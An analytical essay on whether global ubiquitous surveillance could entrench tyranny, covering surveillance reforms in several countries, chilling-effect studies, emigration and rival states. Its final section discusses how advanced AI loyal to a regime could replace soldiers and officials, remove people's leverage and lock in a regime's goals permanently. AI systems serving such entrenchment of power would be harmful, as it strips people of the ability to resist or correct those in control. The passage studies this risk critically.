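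Switzerland's secret files came to light largely by luck. Justice minister Elisabeth Kopp resigned after admitting that she had warned her husband about a criminal investigation, and parliament ordered an inquiry into her ministry. In November 1989 the inquiry reported that the federal police held about 900,000 index cards on people and organizations. Around a quarter covered Swiss citizens living in the country, another quarter covered foreign residents, and many of the entries were trivial or false (Hirter (1989)). A journalist lost his job at a news agency because of the reports on him, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Secret files scandal again looms large*. The police had also monitored 39 government ministers (SWI swissinfo.ch's *Swiss police spied on dozens of government ministers* (2026)).

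In March 1990, 35,000 people protested in Bern. The government let people request their own files, and FECL's *Defeat for opponents of political policing* reported that over 350,000 eventually received copies. The government also moved the surveillance cards to the federal archives and reorganized the police. But in 1998 three quarters of voters rejected a proposal to abolish the political police.

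In 2010 a parliamentary watchdog found that Swiss intelligence had again collected files illegally, this time on 200,000 people. The public reaction was much milder than before. Some newspapers suggested this was because most of the people were foreigners, but SWI swissinfo.ch pointed out that foreigners also made up about two thirds of those in the earlier files. The service later cut its database to 60,000 people.

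Switzerland's surveillance powers are now growing again. In 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the country's bulk interception of international communications lacked adequate safeguards, but gave lawmakers five years to fix them (*Bulk interception of cross-border communication is not compatible with fundamental rights*, 2025). By September 2026 both chambers of parliament had backed wider powers for the intelligence service in principle (Diemer, *Ständerat sagt «Ja, aber» zu mehr Kompetenzen für Nachrichtendienst*, 2026). The plans also include using AI (WOZ, *Überwachung*, 2026).

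Britain destroyed a surveillance database more completely than any of these countries did. A 2006 law created identity cards and a National Identity Register to hold people's fingerprints and personal details. The coalition government that took office in 2010 had promised to scrap both. In February 2011 a minister helped shred about 500 hard drives and 100 backup tapes, according to the government's *ID card database destroyed*.

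But the register held details of only 15,000 people, and hardly anything depended on it yet. Parliament kept some of the old law's data-sharing powers, and foreign residents still had to carry biometric permits. In September 2025 a Labour government announced a new national digital identity scheme, but soon dropped its plan to make it compulsory for workers.

### When reform has succeeded

| Case | Trigger | Method | Result | Later reversal |
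| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| East Germany, 1989–91 | Mass protest as the regime fell | Occupations, then a law on the files | Abolished, with files opened | No successor to the Stasi |
| Romania, 1989–90 | Revolution | Decree | Replaced, with many staff kept | Little reform to reverse |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Failed coup | Division into several agencies | Mostly renamed | FSB regained lost functions in 2003 |
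| Brazil, 1990 | Election promise | Presidential order | Renamed, then neglected | New agency in 1999, then rapid growth |
| South Korea, 1987–94 | Protests, then a civilian president | New law | Cut back | Some powers restored in 1996 |
| Taiwan, 1987–92 | Growing opposition | Reform by the ruling party | One agency abolished, others kept | No comparable revival |
| United States, 1975–78 | Burglary and press reports | Senate inquiry, new law | Cut back | Warrantless wiretapping from 2001 |
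| Switzerland, 1989–90 | Inquiry into a minister | Parliamentary report, protests | Cut back, with files opened | Illegal files on 200,000 people by 2010 |
| Britain, 2010–11 | Change of government | Repeal of the law | Register destroyed | New identity scheme announced in 2025 |

The cases fit the idea that surveillance can be reformed without the regime collapsing only if the courts, the press or an opposition already has some independence. The United States, Switzerland and Britain had all three. Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan had at least an opposition that could organize and compete in elections before the main reforms. In East Germany, Romania and the Soviet Union, the political police lost power only when the regime was falling or had fallen.

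In *Authoritarian Institutions*, Egorov and Sonin (2024) offer one reason dictators rarely reform gradually. A ruler might prefer a slightly freer country, but whoever gains power from the first concession can use it to demand a second. A rational ruler who expects this "slippery slope" to end in his removal will refuse to make the first concession. East Germany's leaders had good reason to fear this, since the Stasi lasted about two months after they renamed it.

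Members of the secret police have a similar fear, because open files could send them to prison. Letting them keep their jobs or secrets may make them less likely to resist, as Brazil's 1979 amnesty may have done, but it also leaves in place people who know how to rebuild the old system.

The Soviet Union after Stalin is a partial counterexample. When Stalin died in 1953, his successors arrested the police chief, Lavrenty Beria, and had him shot. Over the next few years they put the security police under firmer party control and released most political prisoners. They had no free press, independent courts or legal opposition to answer to. They acted largely because they were afraid Beria would kill them. The KGB still watched the population afterwards, so this was a very large cutback rather than an abolition. It suggests reform can also come from powerful insiders who feel threatened by the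 police.

Nine well-known cases can't show how often reform succeeds, because countries where nothing changed have no date to study and are easy to leave out. The cases also aren't independent. Seven of the nine came between 1987 and 1994, as the Cold War was ending, and its end may have mattered more than any country's institutions. The Swiss inquiry, for example, published its report two weeks after the Berlin Wall opened. Courts and newspapers may also be a sign that the political police were weak, rather than the cause of their reform.

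### Which of these triggers would a global system leave?

Elections helped end Britain's register and Brazil's SNI. They could end a global system only if its controllers answered to voters, and one country's voters wouldn't be enough. Britain could shred its hard drives without anyone else's permission, but a parliament that voted to leave Bostrom's system would face pressure or force from other countries. Voters might also want to keep the system. Most Swiss voters chose to keep their political police after a huge scandal, even without being told that civilization depended on it.

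Ubiquitous surveillance would make leaks much harder. The Pennsylvania burglars spent months planning in private, and a system that watched everyone's hands and listened to their conversations would probably have caught them. An official inquiry could work better, because a parliament can demand documents openly. But the Swiss police had been watching ministers for years before parliament found the files while investigating something else.

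Under ubiquitous surveillance, leaders would still compete for power, but plotting would be more dangerous. Nikita Khrushchev sounded out his colleagues one at a time before they moved against Beria. They succeeded even though Beria ran the police, partly because he couldn't hear everything they said.

The Stasi's fall gives more hope, because the Stasi had plenty of information about its opponents and still lost. By December 1989 its officers were demoralized, its orders contradicted one another and its staff would not fight the crowds. The staff of a global system might behave the same way if they lost faith in it. But protesters would also need a place they could occupy to stop the system. The Stasi kept paper files in local offices, where a prosecutor could seal the cabinets. A global system could keep copies of its data in many countries, so its operators could go on using them after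 a crowd had taken over any one building.

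## Does being watched slow dissent, inquiry and moral change?

East Germans had to find one another and learn how many people agreed with them before they could occupy the Stasi's offices. Rulers with a surveillance system might not need to arrest anyone if dissenters kept quiet. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech, reading or association because they may be watched.

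If surveillance discouraged dissent, it could make a tyranny harder to remove. It could also do harm under a well-meaning government if people stopped questioning moral beliefs that later generations would otherwise have recognized as mistakes.

### Fear or conformity?

The usual explanation for why surveillance discourages dissent is that people fear punishment. The US Supreme Court made this idea famous in the 1950s and 1960s, when it struck down vague anti-communist laws because people might avoid lawful speech for fear of breaking them. If so, a believable promise not to punish people should remove most of the effect.

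In *Chilling Effects*, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2025) puts more weight on conformity. He thinks people who feel watched drift towards doing what they believe others expect of them, often without deciding to. Chen (2026), in *Book review*, compares this to a bus stop where everyone queues although no law requires it. Penney told Hendrix (2026), in an interview for *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, that the effect is stronger when people are observed, are uncertain about the rules, are personally targeted or face a powerful watcher. A system like Bostrom's Panopticon would create at least three of these four conditions to a high degree, even if its officers never punished anyone for an opinion.

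Germany's constitutional court has said that someone who doesn't know whether unusual behaviour is being recorded and stored will try not to attract attention (quoted in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, 2025).

Penney told Hendrix that people are "wired to be chilled", but the psychology is less settled. Some early experiments suggested that even a picture of a pair of eyes made people more generous. Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined the available experiments in 2017 and found no such effect. This doesn't refute Penney, because a picture is a much weaker cue than a police camera, but it suggests that people don't respond automatically to every hint of being watched.

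### Reading and searching after Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency. The documents described PRISM, a programme that collects data from companies such as Google and Facebook under Section 702. The surveillance was already several years old, so only the public's knowledge of it changed that month.

Penney's 2016 article, also called *Chilling Effects*, used this to study Wikipedia readers. From January 2012 to August 2014, it tracked monthly views of 48 articles on subjects the US government associates with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after, then measured the gap between the lines at the time of the leaks.

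Views of the terrorism articles fell immediately by just under 25 percent, excluding the article on Hamas, which had huge spikes in views during two wars in Gaza. Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15 percent in the same month, so Penney attributes roughly 10 percentage points of the drop to the leaks. Views of the terrorism articles had been rising before the leaks and began to fall afterward, which he reads as a possible long-term effect. When the Hamas article was included, the trend didn't change significantly.

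Everyone heard about the leaks, so Penney had no true control group and instead used articles on subjects such as government security agencies for comparison. In one version of the analysis, views fell 26 percent for the terrorism articles and 19 percent for the security articles, a gap of only 7 points. After a statistical correction, the drops were 25 and 7 percent. Neither drop for the security articles was statistically significant, but that doesn't mean there was no drop. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than its size.

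The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praised Penney's care but pointed out that he had counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. That could explain part of a gradual decline, but it explains less well why the drop was sudden and why the comparison articles had no similar decline.

Alex Marthews and the economist Catherine Tucker tracked Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries during 2013 and paid nearly 6,000 people to rate how likely each term was to get somebody into trouble. Their paper, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), reports that searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the US government fell by about 10 percent. Penney cites 5 percent, from another version of the paper. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), which discussed an early version, called the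 change "small but definite" and the press coverage a wild exaggeration. Google publishes only an index of relative popularity, so nobody can tell how many searches people gave up.

These two studies support each other, but they concern the same event. The US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion provides another test, with mixed results. Penney and the legal scholar Danielle Citron found that people looked up period-tracking apps less often after the decision, perhaps because prosecutors might obtain the data. But Medical Xpress (2023) reported that searches about abortion and contraception rose most in the states most likely to restrict access. People who badly need information may look for it even when searching is riskier.

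### Speaking up

Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communications researcher, ran an experiment in 2015 with 255 American adults. She had about half of them read a reminder that the National Security Agency monitors people online. She then showed everyone an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes on the Islamic State and asked how likely they were to like it, share it, comment on it or write their own.

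The reminder had no significant effect on its own. It made people less willing to speak only if they thought surveillance was justified and believed that most Americans disagreed with them about the airstrikes. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, people who merely tolerated surveillance reacted in the same way but less strongly.

This fits conformity better than fear, since supporters of surveillance have the least reason to expect the government to harm them. But an effect that appears only when three conditions combine, in a sample of 255, could easily be a fluke. Participants were also only guessing what they would do. In a 2003 survey by the political scientist Brian Krueger, by contrast, people with minority views who thought the government was monitoring them were more politically active online. Perhaps activists are more likely to suspect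 that they are being watched.

People may also fear their friends more than the state. Pew Research Center asked 1,801 adults whether they would discuss the Snowden leaks. Most would discuss them in person, but far fewer would post about them, especially if they thought their online friends disagreed.

### Informers and activists

Knowing that an agency might read your searches is very different from living in a police state. In the 1980s, about one in a hundred East Germans was a Stasi informer. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) tried to measure how this surveillance affected people after the regime ended.

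The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented, so simply comparing heavily and lightly watched places would be misleading. The three economists instead compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Each district's Stasi office chose its own recruitment strategy, while the central government made nearly all other policy, so these counties should have differed mainly in how closely the Stasi watched them.

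Counties with more informers did worse in the years after reunification. Raising the number of informers by a bit more than a third of the average lowered trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect. It also lowered income by €84 a month and increased the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. IZA's *The long shadow of Stasi spying*, which covers an earlier version of the study, reported fewer patents in these counties and estimated that electoral turnout would have been 1.8 percentage points higher without any spying.

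The evidence on Stasi informers is the best evidence that surveillance can do lasting harm, but surveillance may not have caused all of that harm. Stasi offices that recruited informers aggressively may also have harassed people more. The informers were often friends and colleagues of the people they reported on, so discovering them may have damaged trust in a way that a camera wouldn't.

*The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 44 activists, journalists and politicians in Uganda and Zimbabwe who had been under surveillance or strongly suspected it. Many censored themselves, and many found that other people avoided them. One Ugandan who used to speak plainly on television said that "now I have to talk in parables". An activist in Zimbabwe stopped organizing big demonstrations and held small ones with trusted friends,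 because any newcomer might be an informer.

Some people found ways around this. One well-known Zimbabwean said that about a third of what he tweeted came from people who were afraid to say it themselves. The researchers chose people whom surveillance had affected, so the interviews can't show how common such reactions are. Several also feared torture or abduction, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of being watched. But Murray and colleagues cite milder examples from Britain, where landowners who had let anti-fracking protesters camp on their land withdrew permission after the police contacted them.

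### Face recognition at protests

Face recognition threatens one of protesters' main protections, the anonymity of a large crowd. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed police to ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify anyone who attended anyway. Fines could reach 200,000 forints, or about €500. On June 28 more than 100,000 people marched through Budapest, by the organizers' count, far more than in any earlier year. The police later said they wouldn't fine people for attending.

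So a threat of surveillance can backfire, at least when the penalty is mild, the city's mayor supports the march and there are too many people to punish. Since 2025, US immigration agents have used a phone app that identifies people from photographs of their faces. In January 2026, an agent in Maine told a woman who was filming him that she was going into a "nice little database". The government denied keeping a database of domestic terrorists. Large protests against immigration raids continued, but nobody has measured how many people stayed at home.

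Better evidence comes from China, where Martin Beraja and colleagues found in 2023 that local governments bought more face recognition technology after unrest. Good weather usually brings out more protesters, but the increase was smaller in places that had already bought more of the technology. Those places may also have tightened control in other ways, but this is some of the only evidence that face recognition reduces protest, not just reading or posting.

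### How a crime became a right

All these studies concern people who read, say or organize less. The argument about humanity's long-run future also requires that the activities people give up include the ones that start moral reforms, and that losing them would stop reform altogether rather than slow it down.

The cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike, who later co-founded the messaging service Signal, argued for the first of these steps in a 2013 essay. He asked how people could have decided to allow same-sex marriage if the police had perfectly enforced the old laws against gay sex. His reason was that people learn a prohibition is wrong partly by seeing others break it without doing harm.

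In 1950 sex between men was a crime in every American state. That year a few men in Los Angeles founded the Mattachine Society, one of the first lasting American gay rights groups, and organized it in secret cells. The society helped the psychologist Evelyn Hooker find gay men for a study she published in 1957. She gave personality tests to 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men, and experts who saw only the results couldn't tell the two groups apart. Her work helped persuade American psychiatrists to stop classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1973. If surveillance had let police enforce those laws perfectly, the society could hardly have met, and Hooker would have struggled to find anyone to study.

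Boing Boing (2016) argues that the internet lets members of a minority find one another even if they are scattered across the world, and that it does the same for jihadists. An unwatched space that protects the next moral reformers will also protect some of the people Bostrom wants to stop.

The reform of Britain's laws on homosexuality supports the opposite view, that reform comes through open debate. In 1954 a court jailed the journalist Peter Wildeblood, a peer and another man for homosexual offences. The trial embarrassed many people who had never thought much about the law, and the government set up a committee under John Wolfenden to review it. In 1957 the committee recommended legalizing private sex between consenting men. Bishops, academics and members of parliament debated this publicly for ten years, and parliament changed the law for England and Wales in 1967. So strict enforcement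 helped start this reform by making the injustice visible.

Yet the debate also depended on some privacy. Only three men gave evidence to the committee as gay men, and two of them used false names. In about 1785, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote a long defence of legalizing gay sex but didn't dare publish it. It first appeared in full in 1978. Public opinion can silence people without modern surveillance, as it did Bentham, but he could at least write down his argument in private.

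One case can't show that moral progress generally begins in secret. People also break laws in secret for bad reasons, and historians pay more attention to lawbreakers whom later generations admire.

### Why hidden opinion changes suddenly

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what you want because of social pressure. He argues that if enough people do it, nobody knows how unpopular a government or custom is, including the people who privately dislike it.

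Kuran illustrates this with a society of ten people. Each will oppose the government openly once a certain share of the others has done so:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of society that must already be protesting | 0% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 100% |

The first person protests alone. That is only 10 percent of society, so nobody joins, and the government looks secure. But if the second person becomes slightly braver and needs only 10 percent to be protesting, they join. That makes 20 percent, which brings in the third person, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. A change in one person's feelings, too small for an opinion poll to detect, has brought down the government.

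This fits the end of East Germany. When pollsters asked East Germans soon afterwards whether they had expected the revolution, 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported in 2020 that most of the young married men they surveyed in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men did. When the researchers told some of them the true figure, those men were more likely than the rest to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. The experiment shows that hidden agreement exists and that revealing it can change behaviour, although surveillance wasn't the cause of the silence there.

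Police could use surveillance to prevent Kuran's chain reaction by removing the first protester or making the second slightly more afraid. They could also listen to private conversations to find out who was close to protesting, which dictators without such surveillance have to guess. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), a mathematical model of how people respond to threats of punishment, suggests that under perfect surveillance, whether people defy the authorities depends only on how bold they are, not on how strongly they disagree. Somebody with strong objections but ordinary courage would therefore look the same as a loyal supporter.

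Kuran's theory applies whether the hidden opinion is better or worse than the public one. He also applied it to Iran's 1979 revolution, which replaced one repressive government with another.

### From delay to a permanent halt

The measured effects are mostly modest, and a modest chilling effect would probably only delay moral change. If surveillance slowed it by 10 percent, a reform that would have taken 50 years would take about 56. That would be terrible for the people waiting for the reform, but far from an existential catastrophe. The effect could also fade as people got used to being watched. Penney's data end 14 months after the leaks, so they can't show whether readers later went back to the articles they had avoided.

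Kuran's example shows why a small effect might sometimes have a large consequence. If the second person joins only when 20 percent of people publicly oppose the government, instead of 10, the revolution doesn't happen until something else changes. In real societies something usually does change, through a new generation, an economic crisis or an example from abroad. No society has ever had perfect enforcement, so there is no direct evidence that it would stop moral change for good. The danger would be greater if AI systems also held a society's values fixed.

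Defenders of surveillance can also reply that a system looking only for weapons of mass destruction would have left Hooker and the Mattachine Society alone. Bostrom's 99 percent test would have protected them too, since opposition to homosexuality in the 1950s, though widespread, fell short of that level. It might not have protected gay men in Bentham's time. Limiting what the system looks for is a strong answer to the worry about perfect enforcement, provided the limit holds, because people could still break bad laws. It is a weaker answer to the chilling effect, which depends on what people believe about the system, because someone wearing a camera and a microphone can't check what the software ignores. If Penney is right about conformity, even people who trusted the limit might behave more conventionally.

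Safety could also make people more trusting and adventurous. If recordings made violence very rare, someone with unpopular views might feel freer to express them in public, and a persecuted minority would have less to fear from mobs. The East German results suggest the opposite, but they concern a dictatorship's secret network of informers. Nobody has yet studied a population watched all the time by a government it could vote out.

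## What is lost when there is nowhere to leave to and no rival outside?

People who are afraid to protest can sometimes leave instead. In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman called protesting "voice" and leaving "exit". He thought exit usually weakened voice, because the people who would have complained loudest are often the first to leave.

Dictators can benefit from letting their critics leave. In 1980 Fidel Castro let about 125,000 people leave Cuba by boat, including many of his opponents, and he ruled for another quarter of a century. A world government would have nowhere to send its critics, so closing off exit wouldn't strengthen it in every way. But exit can also help bring a regime down, as it did in East Germany.

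### The East German exodus

More than two and a half million people had left East Germany by the early 1960s, according to *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (Bleiker, 1993). The government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop more from leaving. After that, anyone who wanted to leave legally needed an exit visa, and they could lose their job for applying for one.

In late 1983 East Germany relaxed these rules under foreign pressure, and an additional 65,200 people left. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (2025) compares crime in different counties before and after. Crime fell at first where more people had left, which suggests that the government had got rid of some troublemakers. But several years later, more people from those counties were trying to cross the border illegally. They now had friends and relatives in the West, and they had seen that defying the government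 could get someone a visa.

A much bigger opening came from abroad. In May 1989 Hungary's reforming communist government began removing the barbed wire on its border with Austria, and thousands of East Germans gathered in Hungary that summer. A 1969 treaty obliged Hungary to stop them from travelling to a third country without valid papers, and cancelling it required six months' notice, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. Hungarian officials asked East Germany to promise favourable treatment to refugees who went home and applied to emigrate, but East Germany refused. Hungary then suspended the treaty and opened the border after midnight on September 10, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hungarian Liberal Rejects East Bloc Criticism*. Within three days, 15,000 East Germans had reached the West.

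Protests grew at the same time. By Bleiker's figures, 25,000 people demonstrated in Leipzig on October 2, 70,000 a week later and 300,000 on October 23. Some protesters chanted "We want out", while others answered "We're staying here" and demanded reform. Hospitals, factories and public transport were running short of staff, and soldiers couldn't fill all the gaps. Günter Schabowski, the government's spokesman, later recalled that the leadership had concluded the regime couldn't survive prolonged mass emigration. The government opened the borders on November 9.

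Hirschman (1993) concluded in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* that emigration and protest together had brought down the East German regime, although until then people had mostly experienced them as alternatives.

East Germans had an unusually good place to go, because West Germany was richer, shared their language and gave them citizenship. The Soviet Union had also kept the East German regime in power for decades. Soviet troops crushed an uprising in 1953, and Gorbachev's unwillingness to do the same in 1989 may have contributed as much to the regime's fall as the exodus did.

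### Why totalitarian successors went soft

In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, Caplan asks why the main totalitarian regimes didn't last longer. He thinks their weak point was succession. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin had and released most of Stalin's slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping in effect privatized Chinese farming. By 1985 the Soviet party was running out of reliable veterans of Stalin's time, and it chose Gorbachev, who lost control of his moderate reforms. Caplan rejects the idea that economic failure caused the changes in the Soviet Union and Maoist China, because Stalin and Mao were secure while millions starved, and reform came later, when conditions were better.

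According to Caplan, successors softened mainly because free countries existed alongside their own. Senior officials, who were especially likely to see for themselves that people elsewhere were richer and happier, lost faith in their own system. A regime could prevent this by cutting itself off, as communist Albania did. But it would then struggle to borrow foreign ideas and fall behind, perhaps until its rivals could remove it at little risk.

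A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. It could let science and the economy stagnate without a rival overtaking it, and its officials would have no better country to compare with their own.

North Korea is a difficult case for this argument. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son, even though a far richer South Korea is next door. Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland but did not become a liberal. His country has fallen behind, as Caplan would predict, but its nuclear weapons make it very risky to remove him.

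Caplan admits that he has few cases, since the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that it basically counts as one case. He also thinks ordinary dictatorships have much less to fear from comparison, because many are reasonably prosperous. A surveillance state that kept its people comfortable might therefore last a long time even with free neighbours.

### What outsiders have done to regimes

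An outside rival checks a tyranny most directly by defeating it in war. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and drove the Khmer Rouge out of the capital two weeks later. Vietnam was itself a communist dictatorship, so a rival doesn't have to be free to end a worse tyranny.

Refuge can keep an opposition alive for decades. South Africa banned the African National Congress in 1960, and the organization then ran much of its campaign against apartheid from abroad, with its headquarters in Zambia. When the government lifted the ban in 1990, the movement still had leaders who could negotiate.

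People can learn from foreign broadcasts what their own government hides. On October 9, 1989, two East German activists secretly filmed the Leipzig march from a church tower. A West German journalist smuggled the tape to West Berlin, and East Germans watched it on West German television the next day. But foreign television doesn't always weaken a regime. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller reported in 2009 that East Germans who could receive West German channels were more satisfied with their government than those who couldn't, perhaps because the programmes made life under it more bearable.

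Comparison with a rival country seems to have affected Boris Yeltsin. In September 1989, as a member of the Soviet parliament, he visited an ordinary supermarket near Houston, and he later wrote that the full shelves had made him despair for the Soviet people. He left the Communist Party the following year and banned it in 1991. He had already fallen out with the party's leaders, so the visit can't have been his only reason.

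Competition can also make repression or isolation harder to sustain. Gorbachev told the Soviet leadership in October 1986 that the arms race was "overloading our economy", according to a record from *Der Spiegel* that National Review quotes. He wanted agreements with the United States partly to avoid another round of the race. This pressure helps explain his foreign policy, but historians disagree about how much it contributed to his reforms at home.

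### The case against a single government

In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin (2017) opposes world government because he wants people to be free to move, whereas many other opponents are nationalists who distrust immigration. A later version of his essay, published by the Cato Institute, argues that people choose a country more carefully than they choose a party. One vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues, but people who emigrate will live under the government they pick. A world government would remove that choice, along with much of the pressure on states to compete for workers and investment.

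Somin also worries that a democratic world government might become a dictatorship. If the chance of that were 1 percent each year, as he supposes, the risk over a century would be 63 percent. He gives 37 percent, which is the chance that democracy would survive. Even so, he guesses that if a world government existed, the chance of global totalitarianism in the next century or two would be far below half.

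Bostrom concedes that global governance could reduce useful competition and diversity among states and create a "single point of failure". If the wrong people captured it, they might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live.

He has also suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. Caplan replied that a world government would almost certainly begin as a democracy, but he fears it would decay later, when no free country remained outside it.

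### What rivalry costs

Divided power is dangerous too. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) complained of a libertarian bias among people who study catastrophic risk, and reminded them that anarchy has risks, just as government does. The arms race that strained the Soviet economy also left the world with more than 60,000 nuclear warheads by 1986. Jebari and Adler consider war between great powers a much greater threat than terrorism, and would say that eliminating rivals removes one of the main routes to extinction.

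Many people already cannot leave their countries. According to *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain*, 79 percent of autocracies restrict foreign travel or emigration, compared with 4 percent of democracies. Separate states make refuge possible but don't guarantee it, because those who get out still need a country to let them in. In July 1938, delegates from 32 countries met in Évian, France, to discuss Jewish refugees from Nazi Germany, and only the Dominican Republic offered to take a large number.

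Somin accepts that a world government might open borders that nation states now keep closed. If it were a federation, people could also move between regions with different laws. In the United States, for example, Illinois stopped treating gay sex as a crime in 1962, but Texas did so only when the Supreme Court forced it to in 2003. For those four decades, gay Texans could escape that law by moving.

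However, a central government can take such refuges away. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials in the free northern states to help return people who had escaped slavery in the South, and it punished anyone who sheltered them. Thousands of Black Americans fled on to Canada, where the act didn't apply. Somin expects central governments to gain power over time, especially in emergencies, and a federation built to prevent the end of civilization would always have an emergency to cite.

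Inspection is a milder alternative. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites in well over a hundred countries, which remain independent. A chapter on biotechnology in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume describes proposals for a similar agency for biology, which could start by helping governments report on their laboratories. Nuclear inspections don't stop every determined state. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. Because nuclear inspections cover known facilities and materials, a biological version would probably miss someone working at home.

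### Could many states do the watching?

Ubiquitous surveillance doesn't strictly require a world government. Each state could watch its own people under a shared treaty and keep its own army, courts and elections. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already requires every member state to strengthen its own laws against biological terrorism, though it requires nothing close to constant monitoring.

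Suppose ten blocs of countries each ran a separate surveillance system, and each independently had an even chance of being under a tyrant's control at any given time. Compared with a single world system with the same odds, this division would reduce the chance of worldwide tyranny from 50 percent to about 0.1 percent. But it would also raise the chance that at least some people live under a tyrant with these powers from 50 percent to 99.9 percent.

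But the blocs might not be independent. They could all buy their software from the same company, or one could conquer the others. Caplan also thinks that totalitarianism would be more stable than it was in the twentieth century if a handful of totalitarian states divided the world, as in George Orwell's *1984*, because none would show the others a better life. Each would still have to keep pace with its rivals, but those rivals would be fairly stagnant too. The more countries there are, the more likely one is to liberalize and make the rest look bad, so his estimate of the danger depends heavily on how many countries survive.

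Separate systems would also protect people less reliably. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently had a 99 percent chance of keeping its system working for a year, the chance that all of them did would be only about 14 percent. Somin points out that voluntary agreements such as the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer, have solved some global problems. He thinks a few major powers can often do enough by themselves because they produce most of the pollution. That reasoning doesn't work for a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, and forcing every country to comply would bring back something close to a world government.

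The treaty's rules on refugees would be especially important. They could let people move to another member state as long as the new country watched them too. A dissident could then escape persecution, though not surveillance, if the new country didn't share its recordings with the old one. But governments looking for plotters would want to share information and get suspects back, and a dictator could call any exile a plotter.

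Something like this happened in South America in the 1970s. Under Operation Condor, the security services of Chile, Argentina, Uruguay and several other countries shared intelligence on one another's exiles. Agents in one dictatorship kidnapped or murdered people who had fled another. Many others survived because they could still reach Europe or Mexico, which were outside the arrangement.

If every country had to watch its people and none could offer refuge, nobody could make that second escape. The 1969 treaty between Hungary and East Germany had a similar purpose on a small scale, and it failed because Hungary could break it. A treaty against doomsday weapons would have to prevent any country from doing the same, because plotters could cross a border that was open to refugees.

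## Could AI make a surveillance regime permanent?

A global tyranny with no rivals or exiles could still fall as totalitarian regimes have before, because people inside it resisted or its leaders grew old and died. 80,000 Hours thinks advanced AI could help a dictator overcome both dangers.

### Resistance and succession

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) divides rebellions into two kinds. Some succeed because soldiers or officials turn against the regime, or stand aside when they could have saved it. Others succeed even though the regime's supporters oppose them throughout. If AI systems loyal to the regime did the work of soldiers and officials, the first kind could no longer happen, and the second would require rebels strong enough to defeat those systems.

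People have power over a government that needs their work, and AI could take that power away too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests reliably only because they needed human participation. The exodus of 1989 left East German hospitals and factories short of staff, which was partly why the country's leaders had to take it seriously. A government that relied on machines for labour and on AI companies for tax revenue would have much less to fear from a strike.

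It is less clear how much a dictator would gain by not dying. Caplan considers succession the main weakness of totalitarian regimes, but Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. Presumably most dictators lose power in some other way before they would die of old age. But that average may be a poor guide to totalitarian rulers. Stalin and Mao had destroyed their rivals and ruled until they died, so their regimes might have changed much less if they had lived on.

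### Storing a goal and defending it

Finnveden and colleagues ask whether an institution with uncontested military and economic power, such as a world government, could pursue the same goals for millions of years. They assume that somebody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

To become permanent, a surveillance regime would first have to preserve its goals exactly. A written constitution preserves words, but later readers have to guess how its authors would have applied them to new problems. A stored AI mind could answer questions about cases its makers never imagined. Computers can protect a stored mind from random damage by keeping several copies and restoring any that differ from the majority. If each copy independently had a 1 percent chance of damage in a year, the chance that at least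 two of three copies were damaged would be about one in 3,400. With 11 copies, the chance that a majority were damaged would be about one in 2 billion. Keeping copies on different continents would also protect the mind from any local disaster.

The institution would then need AI systems that carried out the goals faithfully. These systems would have to keep learning about the world, which might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could often reset its AIs to an earlier, tested state, or start a fresh copy of the original to judge hard cases. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) compares consulting such a copy to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. If the institution still feared a change of values, it could ban philosophy or halt technological progress.

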